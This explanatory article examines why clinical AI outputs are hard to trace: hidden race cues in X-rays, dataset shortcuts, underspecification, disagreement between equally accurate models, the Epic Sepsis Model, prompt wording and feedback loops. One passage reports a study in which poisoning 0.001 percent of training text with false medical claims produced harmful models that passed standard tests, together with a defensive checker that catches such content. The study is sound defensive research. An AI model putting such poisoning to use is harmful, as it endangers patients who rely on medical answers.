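None of the other factors predicted race nearly as well as the images did. The networks also did as well on X-rays with no abnormal findings (AUC about 0.94). Black patients have denser bones on average, so the team removed the brightest part of each image, where bone appears, and the AUC for Black patients stayed around 0.95. But a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75, so disease may matter more than the other tests suggest.

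Next they degraded the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Performance held up under low-pass filtering until the images were very blurred. Under high-pass filtering, it held up even when the images looked flat gray and the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even images of 4 by 4 pixels gave results better than chance.

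Finally, the team divided each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image. The lungs alone and the image without the lungs each carried some information, but less than the whole image. When the team covered the regions that heat maps marked as important, the AUC dropped but stayed at 0.67 or higher.

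Gichoya and colleagues had the weights and the training data and could run any experiment they liked, but they reported that they could not isolate any image feature responsible for the predictions.

The experiments also show why it is hard to find a cue by removing candidates one at a time. If several cues are each enough to predict race, removing any one of them changes very little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses none of them. Failing to find the cue is therefore not evidence that it is mysterious or biological, since there may be many ordinary ones.

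### What later studies found

Later work supports that reading. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) counted how many pixels had each shade of gray in each of 298,827 chest X-rays and gave a model only those counts. The model distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77, while networks given the full image reached 0.99 in a related test. So part of the information lies in the overall mix of shades, though that mix may itself reflect body build.

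The shades in an x-ray depend partly on how a technician takes the image and how software processes it. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) found that these settings affected predictions of race, and that this partly reflected biases in the original datasets. Gichoya and colleagues had found that networks still predicted race when all the images came from one type of machine or one hospital. The two findings are compatible if the settings are one cue among several.

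Researchers have come closer to locating the information that networks use to predict race from MRI scans of the heart. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, published in 2025, reports that the networks relied mainly on features outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and flaws in the image. Accuracy stayed high after the researchers removed the heart from the scans, and fell when they cropped the scans tightly around it.

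Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, make the strongest claim to have explained the chest X-ray result. Their system uses language models to describe how two large sets of images differ. They trained a network to predict race, picked the X-rays it most confidently classified as White or Asian, and used the system to compare them. Many of the differences had nothing to do with anatomy. For example, the White group had more implanted ports for giving drugs, and seven of the ten main features of the Asian group described a normal-looking X-ray. Shen and colleagues conclude that such non-biological factors largely drive the predictions.

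The evidence doesn't support that much. Their network was right about 75 percent of the time, so it was probably much less accurate than Gichoya's and may have used different cues. On a test where radiologists had confirmed the right answer, the system's first choice was correct in 47 percent of cases. The system also describes how two groups of images differ, not which differences the network used to tell them apart. White patients in the sample could have had more ports without the ports affecting any of the network's predictions.

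### Information that a network holds but may not use

These results matter for decision support because a network trained to find disease may also pick up information about patients' race and use it as a shortcut.

In *Reading Race*, an early version of the race study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) took a network they had trained only to detect disease in chest X-rays. They froze its weights, replaced the last layer and trained the new layer to predict race from the output of the rest of the network. The modified network reached an AUC of 0.86. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* (2024) reports a similar result for networks trained to measure breast density. After further training to predict race, these networks reached 0.79 to 0.83, compared with 0.95 for a network built for the task.

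Information can be present in a network without affecting its output. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports Glocker and colleagues' finding that disease networks held about as much information about race as a network trained on everyday photographs. The photograph network had never been trained to diagnose anything, so any detailed description of an X-ray may contain information about race. Race was much harder to predict from Sutariya and Petersen's own disease network, which followed current advice for reducing bias and gave an AUC of 0.64. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs did not change the AUC at the hospital that supplied the training data, but lowered it from 0.62 to 0.59 at another hospital, with almost no loss in diagnostic accuracy.

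In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether a network's internal values contain information about a patient characteristic and whether a classifier uses that information. They tested how well a simple weighted sum of the internal values of each of six large image networks could predict 24 patient characteristics. Then they subtracted the part of those values that correlated with a given characteristic, trained a new classifier to find chest abnormalities, and measured how much worse it did.

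| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it | Loss in AUC for chest findings after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to predict and by far the most important for the findings, which makes medical sense because heart failure changes how the chest looks. Race was easy to predict but hardly mattered for the findings. The classifiers' accuracy still differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, and removing race accounts for very little of that gap.

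The subtraction removed only the information that a weighted sum can detect. When Kim and colleagues gave the remaining values to a small neural network, it could still predict race with an AUC of 0.91. They repeated the removal for five characteristics with a method that also detects more complicated patterns, and race and sex again mattered least. But these figures are averages over thousands of X-rays. A characteristic that barely changes the average could still decide the result for a particular patient, and a radiologist cannot tell from the averages which patient that is.

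## How training data make outputs hard to trace

The grounds for a network's output are hard to trace back to the patient records it was trained on. The training procedure is short enough to write down, but it blends thousands of records into every weight, and the result depends partly on chance.

### One step of training

Each training case consists of a patient's data and a label, y, which is 1 if the patient developed sepsis and 0 if not. The network computes a risk, p, and a formula called the loss measures how far p is from the label. The usual loss for yes-or-no questions is cross-entropy:

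- loss = −ln(p) if y is 1
- loss = −ln(1 − p) if y is 0

A risk of 0.73 gives a loss of 0.31 if the patient developed sepsis and 1.31 if not.

The program then calculates a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose and all the others stayed the same. It moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

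The designers choose η, the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

The two-input network described earlier computes its risk as sigmoid(3h1 + h2 − 2). For a patient with raised lactate and a raised heart rate, h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the risk is 0.73. The gradient for a weight in the last layer is the predicted risk minus the outcome (1 for sepsis, 0 for no sepsis), times the number that the weight multiplies. If this patient did not develop sepsis, the gradient for the weight of 3 is 0.73, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight falls to 2.927. If the patient did develop sepsis, the gradient is −0.27 and the weight rises to 3.027. The weight on h2 stays the same either way, because h2 is 0 for this patient. The program also adjusts the weights inside h1, by working backward from the output.

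Real training repeats this many times. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They updated the weights after every 16 images and made 30 passes through the data. With 100,000 images, that schedule would require 187,500 updates. Their main network started with weights already trained to classify everyday photographs, rather than with arbitrary numbers, so its final weights depend partly on non-medical pictures.

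Leaving refinements aside, the result for each weight is:

final weight = starting weight − η × (sum of all the gradients)

When a model is trained on 100,000 images in 30 passes, the total change to each weight is a sum of three million gradient terms, one for each image in each pass. Each term depends on the current values of the weights, which earlier images have already changed. A patient's record therefore has no fixed share of a weight's value, so no one can look that share up afterward.

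### Case order and starting values

Suppose two patients both have raised lactate and a raised heart rate, but only one developed sepsis. If the program adjusts only the weight that starts at 3, that weight ends at 2.953 when the program takes the patient with sepsis first, and at 2.955 when it takes that patient second.

The loss of a deep network has many low points, and small differences early in training can affect which one the network moves toward. These differences can come from the order of the cases, the random starting values or a few added records, and they lead to the training opacity described earlier. They hardly matter in a model with a single adjustable weight, because its loss has one lowest point and further training approaches it from either side.

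*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) gives two conditions under which models trained on the same dataset can often disagree. Training has to involve randomness, and the class of models has to be non-convex, which means the average of two models in the class is not always in the class. Neural networks usually meet both conditions.

### Underspecification

The equation a + b = 10 has many solutions, and nothing in it favors one over another. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning often has the same problem. Designers usually judge a model f by its expected loss on cases from the same source as the training data:

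R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)]

A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models with nearly the same low error. Testing on held-back cases from the same source as the training data cannot distinguish these models, so which one the designers get depends on chance.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the DeepMind model that predicts kidney injury, using records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They used three types of recurrent unit and trained each with five random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. All 15 versions did about equally well on ordinary test data.

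The researchers then altered the test records in ways that should matter little to a model based on physiology. In one altered set, they shifted the time of day of every entry. In another, they also removed blood tests not directly related to kidney injury. Performance fell, and the 15 versions differed more from one another. The changes had very different effects on two versions that differed only in their seed, and most of the decisions that flipped in one were for different patients or times than those that flipped in the other.

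The random seed used in training affected how much each version of the model relied on hospital routine, such as when staff draw blood. Two versions could therefore give a patient the same score for different reasons. This reliance may be unnecessary, since a preliminary version trained without the time entries predicted just as well on ordinary test data.

The evidence from medical images is more mixed. Ten networks for diabetic eye disease, again identical except for their starting values, differed more from one another on photographs from a new type of camera than on the standard test set. Ten networks for skin conditions differed in their accuracy on particular skin types, but sampling error could explain the variation for one of the two types where it looked largest.

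### Equal accuracy and the individual patient

Suppose two models predict whether patients will develop sepsis, and each is wrong about 100 of the same 1,000 patients. They disagree about every patient whom exactly one of them gets wrong:

disagreements = 100 + 100 − 2 × shared errors

If two models each give a yes-or-no diagnosis for the same 1,000 patients, and each is 90 percent accurate, they could disagree about anywhere from none of the patients, if they make the same errors, to 200, if they share none. Their accuracy therefore isn't enough to determine what a particular patient should be told.

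This is called predictive multiplicity. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb that two separately trained networks disagree about as often as each is wrong, provided their combined predictions are well calibrated. By that rule, the two networks in this example would disagree 100 times and share 50 errors.

Researchers measured how much a model's answers depend on its random starting weights, using five kinds of medical image and four network designs. For each combination, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. They counted an image as unstable if even one copy gave a different answer from the others. By this low threshold, 1.2 percent of blood-cell images were unstable with one design, and half of the breast ultrasounds were unstable with another.

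Lockfisch and colleagues are too generous in describing nearly all these copies as equally valid. Their main statistical test is conservative, and with only 156 breast ultrasounds to test on, it could not separate copies whose accuracy differed by as much as 16 percent. When they used a test that compares copies image by image, only 12 percent of the other copies of one abdominal CT network were indistinguishable from the best copy on the test images. Some of the instability must therefore come from copies that are worse. Still, a designer who trains one network would have trouble knowing whether it was a good copy, because results on the images used for choosing a model poorly predicted results on the final test.

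Different types of model trained on the same data can also disagree. *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk* (Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho, 2026) compares five popular types, trained on data from 4,377 COVID-19 patients in Brazil to predict death in hospital. The AUCs were all 0.85 or 0.86. All five models were right about 66.5 percent of the test patients and all five were wrong about 11.5 percent. The models disagreed about the remaining 22 percent, so the prediction for those patients would depend on which model a hospital used.

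*Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* reports that changing the measure that designers use to tune a model's settings often altered patients' predicted risks considerably. In most comparisons, though, the models still put over 70 percent of patients in the same category.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) quotes Black, Raghavan and Solon's phrase for what results when equally accurate models disagree, a "crisis of justifiability". A person refused a loan has reason to object if an equally accurate model would have approved it. In a hospital, a full account of why one network flagged a patient would not explain why the hospital had that network rather than an equally accurate one that would not have flagged the patient.

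### Shortcuts in X-ray collections

Training data can contain shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label but have no sound medical connection to it. D'Amour and colleagues mention a neural network for detecting skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 percent at the NIH. As a result, 91 percent of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, but only 20 percent of the others did. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

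Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it misidentified only 12 of 22,062 NIH test images and 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai.

The pneumonia network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on new images pooled from the two hospitals. The AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, since recognizing the hospital doesn't help when every image comes from the same one. It was 0.815 on images from Indiana, but that collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the figure is imprecise.

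These drops could have other causes, so the team controlled how common pneumonia was at each hospital in the training data. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on new images from those two hospitals than when the rates were equal. It did not improve on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that networks exploit the difference between hospitals, but it does not show which patients' results depended on that difference.

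The Brazilian COVID-19 models may have benefited in the same way. Death rates at the five hospitals ranged from 6.9 to 60.8 percent, so any clue to the hospital in a patient's data would also be a clue to the patient's risk of death. Models trained and tested separately at the two hospitals with the highest death rates, which supplied more than half of the patients, had AUCs of only 0.67 to 0.73.

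DeGrave and colleagues examined an even worse case. Like several teams early in the pandemic, they took their images with and without COVID-19 from different sources. The 408 positive images came from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore matched the label perfectly.

In one study, neural networks trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. To find out why, the researchers took the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body and swapped them between positive and negative images. A marker in the style of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, while swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top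 edge of the image also raised the odds, probably because patients in the two sources were positioned differently.

The networks may also have used real signs of disease. Another network, which the team trained to make negative images look positive, changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, along with the markers and borders. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of COVID-19, which is plausible, but they did not measure the share directly.

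Collecting the images more carefully may not be enough. DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset entirely from one region of Spain, and networks trained on it also performed poorly elsewhere. Adding more data does not necessarily help either, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a dataset before training a diagnostic model on it. The researchers trained networks that could respond only to one property, such as sharpness or contrast, and tested whether they could separate positive from negative images. The networks could do so in one public COVID-19 collection but not in three curated by medical professionals. This check can rule out only the shortcuts that someone has built a detector for.

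### Labels that stand for something else

A label may not mean what its name suggests. In Zech and colleagues' Mount Sinai data, the label "pneumonia" meant that software had identified pneumonia in the radiologist's written report. The researchers had trained that software on a few hundred reports. Labels can also reflect the care patients received. An early pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk because hospitals had treated them intensively.

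The best-known case is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients with complex health needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted health care costs, which its makers used as a stand-in for need. Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally sick White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

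According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

Tracing individual scores from input to output would not have been enough to reveal this error, because someone doing so might have found good reasons to expect a low bill. To discover it, the researchers had to compare the scores with separate evidence of how sick the patients were.

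### Text that no one at the hospital has read

A hospital that trains its own sepsis model can examine the records it used, but a company that adapts another firm's large language model usually cannot examine the original training text, because it may run to hundreds of billions of words or more, much of it from the web. Even the firm that collected the text cannot have staff read it all.

Alber, Yang and colleagues mixed false medical information into a widely used public training collection to test how much harm a small amount could do. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that even a small amount could produce harmful models. NYU Langone, the New York health system where part of the team works, gives the amount as 0.001 percent of the training data. Standard public tests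 of medical language models failed to detect the change.

This simulation of deliberate sabotage shows that a model can pass the usual tests while some of its answers rest on text that its hospital-side designers have never seen. It doesn't measure how often clinical products contain such errors. The team also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a structured database of medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content without any information about where in the training text that content came from.

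### Tracing an output back to training cases

Training-data attribution tries to estimate how an output would have changed if a particular case had been missing from the training data. The direct method is to remove the case and retrain the model. One of DeGrave and colleagues' networks took about five hours to train on a single graphics card, so retraining once for each of the 112,120 NIH images would take about 64 years on that card. Chance differences between training runs could also hide the effect of one image.

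Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), estimate the change without retraining:

change in output ≈ (1/n) × g_outputᵀ H⁻¹ g_case

Here n is the number of training cases. g_case lists the gradient of the removed case's loss with respect to each weight, and g_output lists the same for the output in question. H is a table that describes how the average loss curves around the final weights. Removing a case shifts the weights to a slightly different low point of the loss, and H determines how far they move in each direction.

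H has 49 trillion entries for a network with seven million weights, about the size of DeGrave and colleagues' main network, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a single low point, which often isn't true of deep networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi showed in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that the estimates can be poor for these networks.

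Later methods make different compromises. *TRAK* (2023) compresses the gradients and averages over several trained models, which takes much less computing. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) closely estimates the effect of removing cases from one particular training run. But it has to work back through the entire run for each output, so explaining one alert takes at least as much computing as training the model did. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic approximated influence functions for large language models with up to 52 billion parameters, searching only part of the training text. They found that the influence on a typical answer was spread over many passages.

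When training data attribution methods work, they can help designers find mislabeled records, near-duplicates of the current patient, or a group of cases that raised a score. They don't show which features the network learned from those cases. If the most influential images for a COVID-19 result all came from journal figures, a designer might suspect a shortcut but would still have to find out whether it was the side marker, the border or something else. If hundreds of images share a marker, removing any one of them may barely change the output, so a ranking of individual cases may not reveal an important shortcut. A hospital can't use attribution unless whoever trained the model provides the data or runs the analysis.

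### What testing can find without tracing the grounds

Many of these problems show up in a model's outputs, and hospitals can look for them without knowing how the model works. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test:

- A *stratified* test compares results across groups of patients, such as people with different skin types.
- A *shifted* test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as images from another hospital or camera.
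- A *contrastive* test changes one thing in a case and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't, or fails to change when it should.

Testing a network on X-rays from other hospitals would reveal whether it relies on recognizing the two hospitals it was trained on, but could miss shortcuts that also work on the new images. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still identify a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken in outside images. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both the training and test data, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test.

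Designers can find arbitrary predictions by training several copies of a model and comparing their answers for each patient. Lockfisch and colleagues let groups of up to ten copies answer only when all agreed, and left the other cases for human experts. In most of their experiments, this made the answers the groups did give more stable and more often correct. This method can't catch errors that all the copies share, and some chest X-rays were still consistently misclassified.

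D'Amour and colleagues also found that models' results on different stress tests were often only weakly related, so designers need a separate test for each weakness they care about.

Most of these tests measure a model's behavior across many patients, but a contrastive test can also be used for a single patient. If a radiologist suspects that a side marker affected a patient's result, an engineer can cover the marker and run the model on the image again. A large change in the output would be good evidence that the marker mattered for this patient, but the test requires someone to suspect the marker first.

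## How clinicians' and patients' use of a system changes its outputs

A model's weights stay fixed between updates, but the people who use it affect its outputs. Clinicians decide which tests to order and when, and both patients and clinicians choose how to word their questions to a language model. The treatment that follows an alert also changes the patient's outcome, and designers may later train a new version on that outcome.

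### What a test order reveals

A hospital record describes what clinicians did as well as how sick the patient was. It includes a white blood cell count only if someone ordered one, and doctors rarely order one at four in the morning for a patient who seems well.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much the decision to order a laboratory test reveals about a patient. Using the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006, they checked whether merely having had each of 272 common tests helped predict if a patient would be alive about three years later. It did for 233 of the tests, after they adjusted for age, sex and race. Having a test was usually associated with a higher risk of death, but 22 tests, including some typical of routine checkups, were associated with better survival.

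They then compared the result of each test with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. Timing predicted survival more accurately than the result did for 118 of 174 tests. The white blood cell count shows how large the effect can be:

| White blood cell count | When the patient had the test | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 a.m. | 85.4% |
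| Too low | 4 p.m. | 93.0% |
| Too high | 4 p.m. | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the last one | 78.9% |
| Too low | At least a year after the last one | 97.4% |
| Too high | At least a year after the last one | 95.3% |

The hour of a blood test doesn't affect the patient's health, but it can show that a doctor was worried enough to order the test at night, or that the patient was already in a hospital bed. Agniel and colleagues found that the clinical setting explained some, but not all, of the hour's statistical effect.

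These were simple statistical models of one test at a time, so the figures don't show how much a modern sepsis model relies on timing. But the information is available to any model that receives the times of tests or a list of which tests a patient has had. Removing the times may not be enough, because designers still have to represent missing tests in some way. If they use a marker for "not measured", the input directly records that nobody ordered the test.

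Suppose a model's final sum for a patient is −2, which gives a predicted risk of 0.12, and the model has learned to add 1 whenever someone orders a lactate test. A cautious doctor who orders the test raises the predicted risk to 0.27 before the laboratory has analyzed any blood. If another doctor sees the same patient and orders nothing, it stays at 0.12. If the first doctor then treats the higher number as independent evidence of sepsis, they count their own suspicion twice.

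### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic's sepsis model is the best-studied case of a clinical model that may have learned from clinicians' suspicions. The company released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a penalized logistic regression, which puts a weighted sum of its inputs through a sigmoid and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. Its arithmetic is much simpler than the Duke network's, but it also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

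The label had a similar problem. Epic based its definition of sepsis on sepsis-related treatment and care, according to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The model could therefore use early signs of treatment to predict that clinicians would treat the patient for sepsis.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, using a definition of sepsis based on criteria from two federal agencies. The AUC was 0.63. The model sent alerts for 18 percent of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model added little to clinicians' own judgment, since only 7 percent of sepsis cases were ones that it caught and clinicians had missed.

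Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined whether the model was ahead of the clinicians at all. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In about 85 percent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The researchers treated the first such order as a sign that someone suspected sepsis, and measured the model's performance with different cutoffs:

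| Scores included | AUC | Share of alerts that were correct | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before clinicians' first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior author, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Epic replied that other organizations had studied the model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published evidence that it benefited patients. Wiens and Epic could both be right, because a score that reflects one doctor's suspicion might still help if it alerts a nurse or pharmacist who then acts sooner.

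Losing the clues that clinicians leave explains only part of the drop in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. Predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model because the record contains less. At the time of the first order, a typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file, compared with 79 when the patient met the definition. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that ignored orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so the earlier cutoff may account for more of the drop in Epic's model than the missing clues do.

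The method may also have understated both models' performance, because it represented each stay by its highest score before the cutoff, and many patients without sepsis had much longer to reach a high score. Half of the patients with sepsis met the definition within about five hours, while a typical patient without sepsis stayed for more than three days.

Other hospitals obtained different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the first version.

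### Epic's second version

Epic's second version, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals train it on their own records. It seems to depend much less than the first version on clinicians having already recognized sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, its AUCs at four health systems were 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUCs were only about 0.02 higher when they counted scores up to the onset of sepsis. When the model detected a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians did, depending on the health system.

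Clinicians' decisions still feed into the second version, whose inputs include medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic also advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no complete blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. Whether a patient has a usable score in that hour therefore depends on how quickly someone draws blood. The four-system study had to leave out 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases for this reason.

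The study's definition of sepsis depends on clinicians too. A patient counted as a case only if someone took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. If clinicians missed a patient's sepsis and left it untreated, the patient counted as not having sepsis, and an alert for that patient counted as a false alarm. The study therefore can't show how well the model finds the patients who would benefit most from an alert.

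### How people word a question

A language model receives a patient's symptoms as text and has no separate input for medical facts. It processes the whole description as tokens in the same calculation, so spelling, tone and the order of the symptoms can affect its output along with the medical content. Each reply also depends on the whole conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies, so an early misunderstanding can affect every later reply.

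In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues tested how the wording of a patient's description affects language models' advice. They altered descriptions in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged, such as changing or removing the patient's gender, adding typing errors and extra spaces, or making the language more uncertain or dramatic. They asked four models, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit, or receive a resource such as a laboratory test. The alterations raised the rate of advice to manage at home by 7 to 9 percent. Dramatic and slangy language had the largest effect.

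Extra spaces are medically irrelevant, but some of the other changes are relevant. A patient who sounds unsure about having chest pain gives weaker evidence of it than one who is certain, and a patient's sex can affect which diagnoses are likely. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared language models with human clinicians on cases altered in these kinds of ways. The models were more sensitive to changes in gender and style, while the clinicians were more sensitive to changes in format, such as a summary written by a language model.

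This research changes the wording and keeps the facts fixed, but in ordinary use people also choose which facts to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person might consider.

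Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios. Some consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
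| Participants using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well as the other groups at choosing the level of care and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

The conversations suggest two reasons for the gap. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, partly because participants left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. Sixteen began with incomplete information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. In one, the participant never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that could have pointed to gallstones. Participants also failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions that participants finally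 listed were correct only slightly more often.

GPT-4o gave different advice to two participants who had both been given the scenario of a bleed around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues call the messages very similar, but only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important warning sign of this kind of bleed. The model may have been right to respond to that detail. Its advice to the first participant was still dangerous, because the symptoms both described can also mean meningitis. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message might have received different advice on another try. A single pair of conversations can't show whether the advice differed because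 of the added symptom detail, the wording or chance.

The models in this experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues found that neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the participants' results well. Exam results for a newer model would therefore not be enough to show that the problem is gone.

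A language model may select different parts of a patient's record depending on whether a clinician asks "Is there any sign of sepsis?" or "Why is this patient confused?" Rewording a question can also change answers about X-rays, and hinting at an expected answer can make a model more likely to give that answer. Wording is easier to investigate than most other influences on an output because anyone can rephrase the question and compare the answers. Repeating each version several times helps separate the effect of the wording from chance.

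### When a model learns from the treatment it prompted

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same test results and vital signs, and 30 percent of them would have a dangerous event without treatment. A hospital's model correctly predicts a 30 percent risk for each patient. The hospital set the alert threshold at 20 percent, so the model raises an alert for all 1,000. Clinicians treat them all, the treatment halves the risk, and 150 patients have the event instead of 300.

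The hospital then retrains the model on these records. Patients with these results now have the event 15 percent of the time, so the new model gives them a risk of 15 percent, which is below the threshold for an alert. If clinicians depend on the alerts, they stop treating these patients and the number of events returns to 300.

| Model | Predicted risk | Alert? | Events among 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
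| Original | 30% | Yes | 150 |
| Retrained on patients treated after alerts | 15% | No | 300 |
| Retrained again on untreated patients | 30% | Yes | 150 |

This is a feedback loop. The retrained model's figure of 15 percent is an accurate description of its training data, in which everyone received treatment. But the doctor needs to know the risk without treatment, and the two differ by an amount that depends on how clinicians responded to the old model:

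recorded risk = untreated risk × (1 − share treated × reduction in risk from treatment)

If clinicians treated only half of the patients after an alert, the recorded risk would be 0.30 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 22.5 percent, and the retrained model would still raise alerts. It would stop only if clinicians treated more than two-thirds of the patients. Retraining is therefore more likely to make a good model worse when clinicians follow it more reliably.

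Nobody could discover this by inspecting the retrained weights. An engineer might find that a high lactate counts for less than it used to, but could not tell whether lactate had become a less reliable predictor or treatment had improved. Adding treatment to the inputs would help only if the records included similar untreated patients. This example has none, so the designers would need records from before the alerts began.

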